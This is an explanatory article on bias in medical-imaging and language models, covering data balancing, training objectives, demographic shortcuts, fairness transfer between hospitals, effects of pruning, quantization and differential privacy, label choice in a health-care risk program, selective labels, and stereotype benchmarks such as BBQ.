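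Adding languages to the training data may not be enough to prevent bias. Mehda and colleagues describe models that grouped medical reports by language rather than by disease, placing Spanish reports far from English reports with the same meaning. One training method, Med-UniC, is designed to prevent this, but its developers used only English and Spanish.

### Why balancing the data may not be enough

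If a group is scarce in the training data, an obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers from every group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tried this with chest X-rays from Boston. They took 5,576 images from each of five racial categories, which left out about 85% of the 180,300 available. They trained encoders, the parts of models that turn images into lists of numbers, on either this balanced set or the full one.

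Balancing the encoders' training data did not narrow the gap in false alarms between racial groups. Per 100 X-rays without the finding, the groups with the most and fewest false alarms differed by a median of 8.9 with encoders trained on the full set and 9.6 with encoders trained on balanced data. The difference was 9.3 with an untrained encoder that had random settings, so the gap can't have come mainly from the encoder's training data.

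However, the researchers balanced only the encoder's data. They used ordinary, unbalanced data to train the classifier that makes the diagnosis and to set its threshold. Their experiment therefore shows that balancing a foundation model's own data can fail, but it doesn't test balancing at every stage.

The threshold seems to matter most for race. Across 117 models built on public encoders, the median difference between racial groups at the Boston hospital was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and at Stanford it was 6. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, but the test in Boston could typically detect only differences above about 0.08, so smaller differences in how well the models rank patients may exist there. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of white patients',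 but also found only 50% of the Hispanic patients' cases and 70% of the white patients'. As with CheXzero, lower overall scores for Hispanic patients would explain both differences. Unlike with race, AUC varied significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they didn't test a new threshold. They cite an earlier study that reduced a racial gap in missed illness by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, such as front-to-back and back-to-front. Setting thresholds by view has a practical advantage over setting them by race, because the clinic applies the same threshold to everyone X-rayed from the same view.

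Two groups with 5,000 images each can still differ in how common the illness is, how clear the images are and how reliable the labels are.

### What training rewards

Training normally adjusts a model to minimize its average error. Suppose 90% of the training examples come from group A and 10% from group B, and the developer could end up with either of two models. One has an error rate of 5% for group A and 20% for group B, and the other has an error rate of 8% for both. Training would normally favor the first model because its average error is lower (6.5% versus 8%), even though its error rate for group B is higher.

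- First model: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%
- Second model: 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 8% = 8%

Training will favor the first model, even though its errors are four times as common in group B. With this mix, a one-point improvement for group A counts as much as a nine-point improvement for group B. Training would favor the second model only if group B made up more than 20% of the examples, or if the developer weighted group B's errors as though it did. The conflict also disappears if some model can reach a 5% error rate for both groups, so it is most serious when the groups need different rules and the model lacks the capacity or the data to learn both.

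The remedy is to change the training objective, for example by giving scarce groups more weight or by minimising the error of whichever group is doing worst. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods on 3,456 conventional X-ray models trained on the Boston images. After ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. Rebalancing the examples reduced such gaps only in some cases. Training for the worst-off group closed the gap with little change in overall AUC, as did training the model to discard demographic information.

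Models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to do worse on other measures. When the task was to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease, they tended to have larger gaps in calibration, and the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age. A method can also shrink a gap by making the model worse for the group it served best, which researchers call levelling down. For example, if the miss rates for two groups go from 10% and 20% to 20% for both, the gap closes without helping any patient.

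### Image-text matching

CheXzero and many other medical models learn by matching images to text. During training, the model receives a batch of X-rays and their reports. It learns to give each X-ray a high similarity to its own report and a low similarity to all the others:

loss for image i = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and report j, and τ is a number that controls how sharply the model must separate them. The loss falls when image i moves closer to its own report or further from any other report, even one that describes the same illness. If 26 patients in a batch of 256 have fluid around the lungs, the model learns to push each of their X-rays away from the 25 other patients' reports that also mention the fluid.

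Mehda and colleagues explain that developers often use a language model to shorten clinical notes, which makes training more likely to treat similar cases as unrelated. They report that poor summaries are more common in the records of minority patients, so this error could affect those patients' cases most.

Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest that this mechanism, though plausible, isn't the main cause of racial gaps on X-rays. They found a significant gap in false alarms in 96% of the models whose encoders had learned from image-report pairs, 95% of those whose encoders had learned from images alone, and 94% of those whose encoders had learned from disease labels. Removing words for race, sex and age from the reports also made little difference. Researchers have developed fairer matching methods, but Mehda and colleagues note that one of the main ones, Robust FairCLIP, can handle only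 one attribute at a time.

### Demographic shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. In PAPILA, a collection of eye photographs, the healthy people are younger than the people with glaucoma. A model can therefore do fairly well by recognising old eyes, but it will tend to raise false alarms for healthy older patients.

Shortcuts are difficult to identify because age can also be medically relevant. If removing information about age makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, it may have been using age as a shortcut. But glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, so the removal may also have deleted signs of the disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a way to tell these explanations apart:

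1. Pair each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither attribute predicts the diagnosis.
2. Train a simple classifier on the foundation model's features for these pairs.
3. Remove the directions in the features that correspond to age and sex, and train the classifier again.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing directions based on randomly shuffled ages and sexes.

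The removal should still reduce accuracy if age and disease really look alike, but not if the model was using a shortcut.

On PAPILA, removing age and sex from the features of three foundation models lowered the AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. The loss disappeared after Sharma matched 79 pairs by age. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a small loss remained after matching by age but disappeared after matching by sex as well. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain every loss in the study.

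That conclusion is probably right for PAPILA, where the age difference is built into the data, but the test can miss overlap that exists. To check the test, Sharma added an artificial overlap between disease and age to the features of one model, RETFound. The full loss grew from 0.022 to 0.081, but the loss after matching was 0.004, below the 0.005 that Sharma treats as the smallest detectable effect.

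Yang and colleagues found that X-ray models whose features revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps in missed illness. For age and the "no finding" label, the correlation was 0.82. This suggests removing demographic information from the features, but Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show that complete removal can create new bias. If the features look the same in every group, the model must flag the same share of every group. As with any rule of equal selection rates, this forces mistakes when the groups' rates of illness differ:

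error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |illness rate in A − illness rate in B|

If 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points, however good the images are.

An alternative to removing all group information from the features is to make them look the same only among people with the same outcome, such as ill people in both groups. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, complete removal widened the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79. The alternative cut the gap to 0.08 and kept the AUC at 0.86. But on data about crime in US communities, the alternative widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

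These findings seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who closed gaps by removing demographic information. Parikh and colleagues argue that most removal methods don't remove all of it, and that the benefit comes from the milder effect of trying to remove it. In *Drop the shortcuts*, the gentler approach of randomly altering the training images improved fairness and made demographics harder to detect.

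### Fairness at a new hospital

A developer can impose a fairness constraint by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = average error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. But the developer calculates the gap on the training patients, and other patients may differ from them.

Yang and colleagues trained models on the Boston images and tested them on X-rays from five other datasets. Models that were more accurate in Boston were reliably more accurate elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. Fairness did transfer in some cases, such as for fluid around the lungs and age, where the correlation was 0.98.

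In another test, a model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

Some fairness measures are more likely than others to change when a model is used somewhere new. Suppose a model finds 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups, and 20% of each group is ill. It will flag 24% of each group, so both error rates and selection rates are equal. At a new hospital, 40% of group B is ill, so the model will flag 38% of group B and still 24% of group A. Its error rates remain equal. Parikh and colleagues prove that this will happen if ill and healthy people in each group look the same at both hospitals. If they look different, because of a different scanner or more advanced disease in one group, the error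 rates can become unequal too.

Differences between hospitals can also look like differences between races. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from several hospitals, 40 of their 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC. None had a significant gap within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. Most of the Black patients in the pooled data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a model that did better at one hospital would appear to do better for one race.

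Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the models whose features encode the least demographic information, because on average those models had smaller gaps between groups at new sites than the models that were fairest in Boston. The advice is reasonable, but the published p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison covers only 42 settings, and the p-value apparently comes from 1,000 bootstrap samples, as in the comparison of CheXzero with radiologists. A hospital can be more confident in its choice if it tests the candidate models on its own patients.

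### Smaller and compressed models

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them. Pruning removes parts of a model, and quantization stores its numbers less precisely, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16. In 2020 Sara Hooker and colleagues showed that both methods could leave an image classifier's overall accuracy almost unchanged while greatly increasing its errors on a small set of under-represented examples. A compressed model has less capacity to represent rare patterns, and errors on so few examples barely change the average.

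Kolluri and colleagues tested pruning on a more recent kind of system, which connects a Whisper encoder to a language model. They removed layers from the largest of three Whisper encoders, retrained the part that connects it to the language model, and measured word error rates on 26,417 recordings of American speakers.

| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian | White | Black | Gap between Black and Asian |
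|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 20.6% | 27.2% | 13.5 points |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 20.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 22.7% | 34.3% | 18.0 points |
| 6 | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 20.6 points |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 24.5 points |

Removing two layers improved average performance but made the system worse for Black speakers, even though they supplied more recordings than any other group. A developer who looked only at the average would have released the pruned version.

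That first step is the least certain part of the result. The p-value for the rise among Black speakers is 0.009, but a Bonferroni correction for the seven ethnic groups would require a value below about 0.007. The researchers also resampled recordings rather than speakers and trained each version only once, so a change of 0.9 points could be due to chance. The growth of the gap from 13.5 to 24.5 points is much harder to explain by chance.

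Model size alone made less difference. Before pruning, all three sizes of Whisper had about twice the error rate for Black speakers as for Asian speakers. Pruning didn't always widen relative gaps. On another set of English recordings, the error rate for speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents was about 1.4 times the rate for speakers with US accents, both before pruning and after eight layers were removed.

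Further training after pruning partly remedies this. It reduced errors for every group, but with ten layers removed, it recovered 8.0 points for Asian speakers and only 3.3 for Black speakers. Kolluri and colleagues recommend judging a compressed model by its error rate for the group it serves worst, as well as by its average error rate.

Quantization has less predictable effects on language models. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on questions designed to reveal social bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score didn't change significantly. Within a single model, bias could worsen by up to 18.6% for some groups and improve by up to 14.1% for others. These are the extremes of many comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates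 them. The switches were most common where the original model was unsure of its answer, and larger models weren't consistently more stable.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that compression can reduce or increase bias. On one test, the difference between groups in how often a Llama model gave a favourable answer was 6.1 before compression. It fell to 0.4 with one 4-bit method and rose to 13.8 with an 8-bit method, which compresses the model less. Stronger compression does not always make a model less fair, so a developer has to test the exact version that people will use.

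In *Fair-GPTQ*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025) present a quantization method that takes stereotyping into account when rounding each number. The compressed model was less biased than the original and kept at least 90% of its accuracy on general tests. Losing up to a tenth of a model's accuracy could still be a serious drawback, depending on the use.

### Noise added for privacy

A model can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much any one record can influence the model and adding random noise. Both steps can make the model less accurate for small groups. Unusual examples would often change the model more than common ones, so the limit reduces their influence more. The noise also affects small groups more because they have fewer records to average it out.

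*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) compares the noise in a private estimate of a group's rate with ordinary sampling error:

- sampling error ≈ √[q(1 − q) / n]
- privacy noise ≈ √2 / (εn)

Here q is the rate, n is the number of people in the group, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose q is 20% and ε is 0.1. In a group of 10,000, the sampling error is 0.4 percentage points and the privacy noise is 0.14 points. In a group of 100, the sampling error is 4 points and the privacy noise is 14 points. Making the group 100 times smaller multiplies the sampling error by 10 and the privacy noise by 100.

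In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that differentially private training made a program that guesses gender from photographs less accurate for everyone, especially Black people. But *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* reproduces an experiment on the Adult census data in which private training at ε = 0.1 barely changed accuracy or the gap between groups. Adding a fairness constraint cut the difference in favourable predictions from 0.136 to 0.048 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

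*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, 2025) found that private training can widen the gap between groups on one measure but not on another. Tuning the training settings improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but didn't reliably remove the gaps, and each round of tuning reveals a little more about the data. A newer method, *SoftAdaClip* (2025), limits each record's influence more gradually and reduced the differences between groups in its developers' tests. There is little evidence on any of these remedies in medicine. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of the field, found that hardly anyone had tried to build fairness into private training.

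### Filters and preference training

Developers often filter training text to remove offensive material, but a crude filter can also remove some groups' language. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a collection of web pages that Google used to train its T5 language model. C4's creators had deleted every page that contained a word on a blocklist, which removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned English. A developer can avoid much of this loss by checking the removal rate for each dialect before training and judging whole passages instead of single words.

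After the main training, developers usually show people pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind these raters prefer. The model may work better for people who resemble the raters. Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang found in 2024 that this preference training created performance gaps between dialects of English, although it also improved performance in several other languages. Preference training may also explain why some models favor women and Black candidates in hiring tests, as Castleman and colleagues suspect, but confirming that would require giving the same résumés to a model before and after this training.

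Developers usually compress a model last, after preference training, so compression can change the results of that training. Hua and colleagues used preference training to make a model less certain of its answers, and quantization, a form of compression, then changed more of those answers.

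## Does unequal accuracy prove unfairness, and does equal accuracy rule it out?

The answer to both questions is no. A model may be less accurate for one group because that group's cases are harder to predict from the available information. It may also predict the wrong thing with equal accuracy for every group. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, an influential study of X-ray models, defines bias as a difference in performance between groups. A tester who uses that definition will sometimes call a model biased when nobody could improve it, and will sometimes pass a model that does serious harm.

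### Gaps in a perfect model

The best possible predictor built from a given set of records gives each person a score equal to the true rate of illness among people with the same recorded features. Pfohl and colleagues show that even this predictor usually performs differently across groups whose data differ.

As in the earlier clinic example, suppose everyone has either a 10% or a 60% risk of an illness. A model estimates each person's risk exactly and flags everyone at 60%. Here are the results for two new groups of 1,000 people.

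| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 10% risk | 800 | 400 |
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Ill people flagged | 120 | 360 |
| Ill people missed | 80 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| Share of ill people found | 60% | 90% |

The model is right more often for group A but finds a larger share of the ill people in group B, so a tester could accuse it of bias against either group. Yet no other rule based on these risks would be more accurate for either group.

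The tester can check whether the mix of risks explains the gaps by reweighting group A to match group B. Each person at 10% risk counts as half a person, and each person at 60% risk counts as three. Group A then has the equivalent of 400 people at 10% risk and 600 at 60% risk. The model has 72% accuracy on the reweighted group and finds 90% of the ill people, so both gaps disappear.

The share of ill people a model finds can also depend on the mix of obvious and borderline cases, though testers sometimes assume that leaving healthy people out of the calculation avoids this kind of problem. Bissoto and colleagues compared 15 clusters of chest X-rays and found that accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. The share of images showing an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the clusters, which may explain part of the variation in accuracy. The researchers argue that it can't explain everything,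 because the share of cases found varied even more than accuracy did. They are right that something else must differ, but it could be the mix of obvious and borderline cases rather than a flaw in the model.

### Why groups differ

Whether a gap counts against a model depends partly on why the groups' data differ. Pfohl and colleagues work out what to expect in each case using causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what.

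In the simplest case, the groups differ in their features, but people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group. For example, one group might be older, but two people of the same age have the same risk. The worked example is a case like this. Adding group membership to the best possible model wouldn't improve its predictions, and the gap disappears when we compare people with the same features.

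In another case, an illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both. A model that can't distinguish the groups will find the same share of cases in each, although its precision will differ. A model that also uses group membership can predict more accurately by flagging the illness more readily in the group where it is more common. It will then find a larger share of that group's cases and raise more false alarms there, so the more accurate model has the larger gap in error rates.

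The relationship between the features and the outcome can also differ between groups. Suppose a cough means a 40% risk of illness in group A and a 20% risk in group B, because of a workplace hazard that nobody recorded. A model trained on equal numbers of coughing patients from each group, without being told which group they belong to, will give them all a score of 30%, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. The developer can fix the scores by recording the hazard or, less satisfactorily, by telling the model the group.

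Real data often combine several of these differences. Even the best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance on every measure in any of the cases the researchers study.

### A controlled comparison

Pfohl and colleagues propose a general version of the reweighting above. The tester chooses something to control for, such as age, and estimates the probability that a person with a given value of it belongs to the group in question. These probabilities become weights, which make the whole population resemble the group. The tester then calculates:

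remaining gap = model's result for the group − model's result for the weighted population

In the worked example, the two groups together contain 1,200 people at 10% risk and 800 at 60% risk. Group A includes two-thirds of the low-risk people and a quarter of the high-risk people. The weighted population therefore has the equivalent of 800 people at low risk and 200 at high risk. The model is 84% accurate for this weighted population, the same as for group A, so the remaining gap is zero.

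These weights always lie between 0 and 1. Reweighting one group to match another, by contrast, can produce very large weights when few people in the first group resemble those in the second, and the result can then depend on a handful of people.

The tester can control for the features, the true outcome or the model's own score. Controlling for the score is the sufficiency test described earlier.

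The researchers first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew why the groups differed. For each of seven settings, they generated 70,000 artificial people, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. The results generally matched the theory. Controlling for the features explained the gaps only when the groups differed only in their features, or when the features almost identified the group. Controlling for the outcome explained them only when the groups differed only in how common the outcome was and group membership wasn't one of the model's inputs.

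They then used US census survey records from California to predict whether each of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether each of about 729,000 people on lower incomes had public health insurance. The true rates differed widely between racial and ethnic groups. In the income data, about 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people earned more than $50,000. In the insurance data, 29% of Asian people and 51% of Black people had public insurance.

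For income, features such as occupation, education and working hours explained much of the difference in performance, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly. For insurance, the features generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. When the insurance model didn't know a person's group, the same score also corresponded to different true rates in different groups. A tester who saw only the raw gaps would have no reason to treat the two models differently, even though the insurance model is the one that needs more information.

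### What the controlled comparison can miss

The researchers warn that their method can't distinguish a poor model from an unavoidable difference. Suppose a model got the worked example backwards, flagging everyone at 10% risk and clearing everyone at 60%. It would be right for 16% of group A and 28% of group B. Reweighting group A would raise its figure to 28% and remove the gap, even though the model is usually wrong for both groups.

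A more realistic model might work badly only on patients with several illnesses, because its training data included few of them. If such patients are more common in one group, controlling for the number of illnesses will make the gap disappear. But the developer could have reduced the gap with better training data. The census results may include such a case. The income scores were unreliable for a small category combining Native American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity to the shared model didn't correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the shared model may have fitted this category poorly because it contained so few people. So before accepting that a gap is unavoidable, a developer should try to build a model that does better for the group.

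The method also fails when the features nearly identify the group. The weights are then close to 1 for the group's own members and close to 0 for everyone else, so the tester compares the group with itself and finds no gap, whatever caused the original one. This is a serious problem for X-rays, which reveal a lot about a patient's age and sex. Controlling for everything in the image could explain away almost any gap between old and young patients.

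### Controlled comparisons of X-ray models

Testers of medical-imaging models can instead control for a few recorded facts. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) re-examined the kind of gap that the underdiagnosis study had reported. They set a conventional model's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. On the Stanford images, the model wrongly gave a clean result to 23% of Black patients' X-rays that showed a finding, compared with 20% for white patients.

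But the Black patients were several years younger on average, and disease rates differed between the groups. The researchers therefore drew new test sets from the same images, with equal numbers from each racial group and similar ages and disease rates across groups. The figure for Black patients fell to 20%, and the gap disappeared.

The gap remained for fluid around the lungs. The model found 71% of Black patients' cases and 77% of white patients' before the adjustment, and 72% and 78% after it. The 95% interval for Black patients narrowed from 68–74% to 71–73% only because the researchers drew the same images repeatedly, so the adjusted figures are less certain than they look. Still, there is no sign that age or the rate of disease explains this gap.

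*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* applies the same adjustment to models built on a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 X-rays. For detecting fluid around the lungs, Youden's J was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the models' average across groups. For recognising X-rays with no finding, it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average. A conventional model had much smaller gaps.

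The researchers tested both kinds of model on the same adjusted test sets, so differences between patients alone can't explain why the foundation model's gaps were larger. Part of the cause must be the model itself or how the researchers adapted it. More than 700,000 of its training images came from India, which may have contributed to the racial gap, but the researchers couldn't check this because they lacked detailed information about the training data.

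### Equally accurate at predicting the wrong thing

All these comparisons depend on the label measuring what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where it didn't. US health systems used a commercial program (not a foundation model) to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The industry estimated that programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year.

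The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

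The program did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, for instance, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A test of calibration against cost, the program's own label, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduce the care that Black patients receive. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate their illness.

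To estimate how this affected which patients were chosen, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody choosing patients can know in advance.

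A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that the researchers trained in the same way, without race as an input, each to predict a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
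| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and each model predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

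A developer may be able to check labels before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool, AEquity, that compared the same three labels using only 1,024 patients. But such a tool can compare only the labels a developer already has. If every recorded measure of health depends on access to a doctor, comparing them may not reveal the problem.

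### People whose outcomes nobody recorded

Test data can also mislead by leaving people out. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a bank that knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and employers have it too with the applicants they reject. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model only on the people selected can be highly misleading about its fairness.

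Suppose two groups each contain 600 loan applicants who would repay. In the past, the bank lent to 500 of them in group A but only 200 in group B. A new model approves 90% of the good borrowers who resemble past customers and 40% of the rest. In the bank's records, the model appears to reject 10% of good borrowers in each group. It actually rejects 110 of the 600 in group A, or 18%, and 260 of the 600 in group B, or 43%.

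The damage depends on how people are selected into the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on features the model uses, the best possible model remains correct for the people left out. If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, the model is generally wrong for them. In one of their simulations, healthy people had an 80% chance of entering the data, while ill people had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. A model that uses group membership would then score people whose true risk is 40% at about 29% in the first group and 17% in the second. The model would still appear perfectly calibrated for both groups on test data collected in the same way.

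Medical labels have a similar weakness, because developers often label untested patients as healthy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* advises developers to find out who received tests and referrals before trusting the labels.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI*, compared testing rates in about 878,000 emergency visits to hospitals in Boston and Michigan. In Boston, white patients received a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits and Black patients in 60.5%. When the researchers matched visits by Black and white patients on age, sex, complaint and urgency score, the difference shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

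In the matched visits, white patients were also slightly more likely to have blood cultures, which doctors use to look for serious infections. But Black patients were about 2 percentage points more likely to have a troponin test, which can reveal a heart attack. The direction of the bias in the labels could therefore depend on the disease. Chang and colleagues couldn't measure the effect on any model, because that would require true diagnoses for the untested patients.

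Some methods can partly make up for missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to predict them, though that model may make mistakes about people unlike those in the records. A hospital could test a random sample of patients it would normally leave untested, and a bank could make small loans to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject.

### Does explaining a gap excuse it?

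Some critics worry that statistical explanations make injustice look acceptable. Kusner and Loftus, in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020, reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood), warn that an algorithm can "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". In the census income task, for example, a tester may stop looking once occupation explains why a model performs differently across racial groups, even though discrimination may have affected who got which job. A tester could make almost any gap disappear by controlling for enough consequences of unfair treatment.

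The best reply is that people need to know what causes a gap before they can remedy it, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues argue in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). In the hospital program, removing race would have changed nothing, because the program already excluded it. Adding more Black patients to the training data or predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the main problem. The manufacturer could reduce the bias because the researchers had traced it to the label.

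This reply justifies looking for an explanation, but it doesn't make an explained gap acceptable. In the worked example, the model misses 80 ill people in group A, and they go untreated whether or not the model is to blame. A clinic could look for another test that separates the ill people at 10% risk from the healthy ones. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled comparisons alongside the ordinary results for each group, so that the size of the harm stays visible. They also advise testers to use their knowledge of how the data arose to decide what to control for. Testers usually can't decide this from the data alone, because several causal explanations can fit the same records equally well.

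## Does a test of the base model predict bias in its applications?

Many products can run on one foundation model, so it would save a lot of work if the provider could test the base model for bias and correct it once for every product. Small organisations would gain the most. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) lists what a developer may need in order to correct bias in each application separately: a modified training objective, a fairness measure suited to the task, labels for attributes such as dialect, and demographic data about users.

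A single test and correction is not enough, because a model that looks fair on a general test may still behave unfairly in use, and the correction may not survive what customers do to the model afterwards.

### Questions about stereotypes

One of the most widely used general tests is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. It has more than 58,000 questions about characteristics such as age, race, religion and disability. Here is an invented item in the same style:

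- Ambiguous version: A girl and a boy were talking about their maths exam. Who is bad at maths?
- Clear version: A girl and a boy were talking about their maths exam. The girl had come top and the boy had failed. Who is bad at maths?

The model can choose the girl, the boy or "can't be determined". The right answer is "can't be determined" for the ambiguous version and the boy for the clear one. A model that relies on the stereotype will pick the girl. Other versions swap the two children or ask who is good at maths, so that a model can't do well by always picking the same child.

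For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped picks − 1)

The share includes only answers that name a person. Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions, says "can't be determined" to 900, picks the stereotyped person 80 times and picks the other person 20 times. Its accuracy is 90% and its share of stereotyped picks is 80%, so its bias score is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. A model that never guesses on the test scores zero, no matter how it would have guessed, but it has to guess when a user asks what salary to request.

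Developers have reported BBQ results for years. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google tested PaLM 2 on the benchmark and that Anthropic reported an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2. BBQ is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on it, as does Anthropic's system card for another model.

Lum and colleagues call such benchmarks "trick tests". Hardly any user would ask a model to guess, from almost no information, whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, so it is unclear what harm a bad score predicts.

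### Stories, salaries and code

Lum and colleagues compared short tests of gender stereotypes with tasks that people really give to language models, which they call RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects". In one short test, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" has too many clients, and the model must say who the pronoun refers to. A biased model gives the right answer a higher probability when the physician is "he". In the other short test, the model continues a phrase such as "accountant is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of male and female words.

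For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers. They generated 30 or 64 texts for each occupation and task, and counted pronouns to see whether each text was about a man or a woman. They then calculated three scores, each averaged over the occupations:

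- Stereotype: the share of texts that match the occupation's usual gender, minus the share that don't.
- Neutrality: the size of the difference between the male and female shares, whichever is larger.
- Skew: the male share minus the female share.

A model that treated every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, and followed the gender stereotype for every other occupation, would score 1 for stereotype and neutrality but 0 for skew.

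Three of the models were different sizes of Llama 2. On the short tests, the middle size was the least biased by all three scores. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, which were the English exercises scored for neutrality and the bedtime stories scored for skew. Picking one of the three sizes at random would find the least biased one in three of nine comparisons on average. Results for the other four models, from Google's Flan-PaLM family, were similar.

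The study tested too few models to rule out a moderate relationship between the two kinds of test. However, results on the realistic tasks also agreed poorly with each other, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced product descriptions. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by replacing BBQ with a bedtime-story test.

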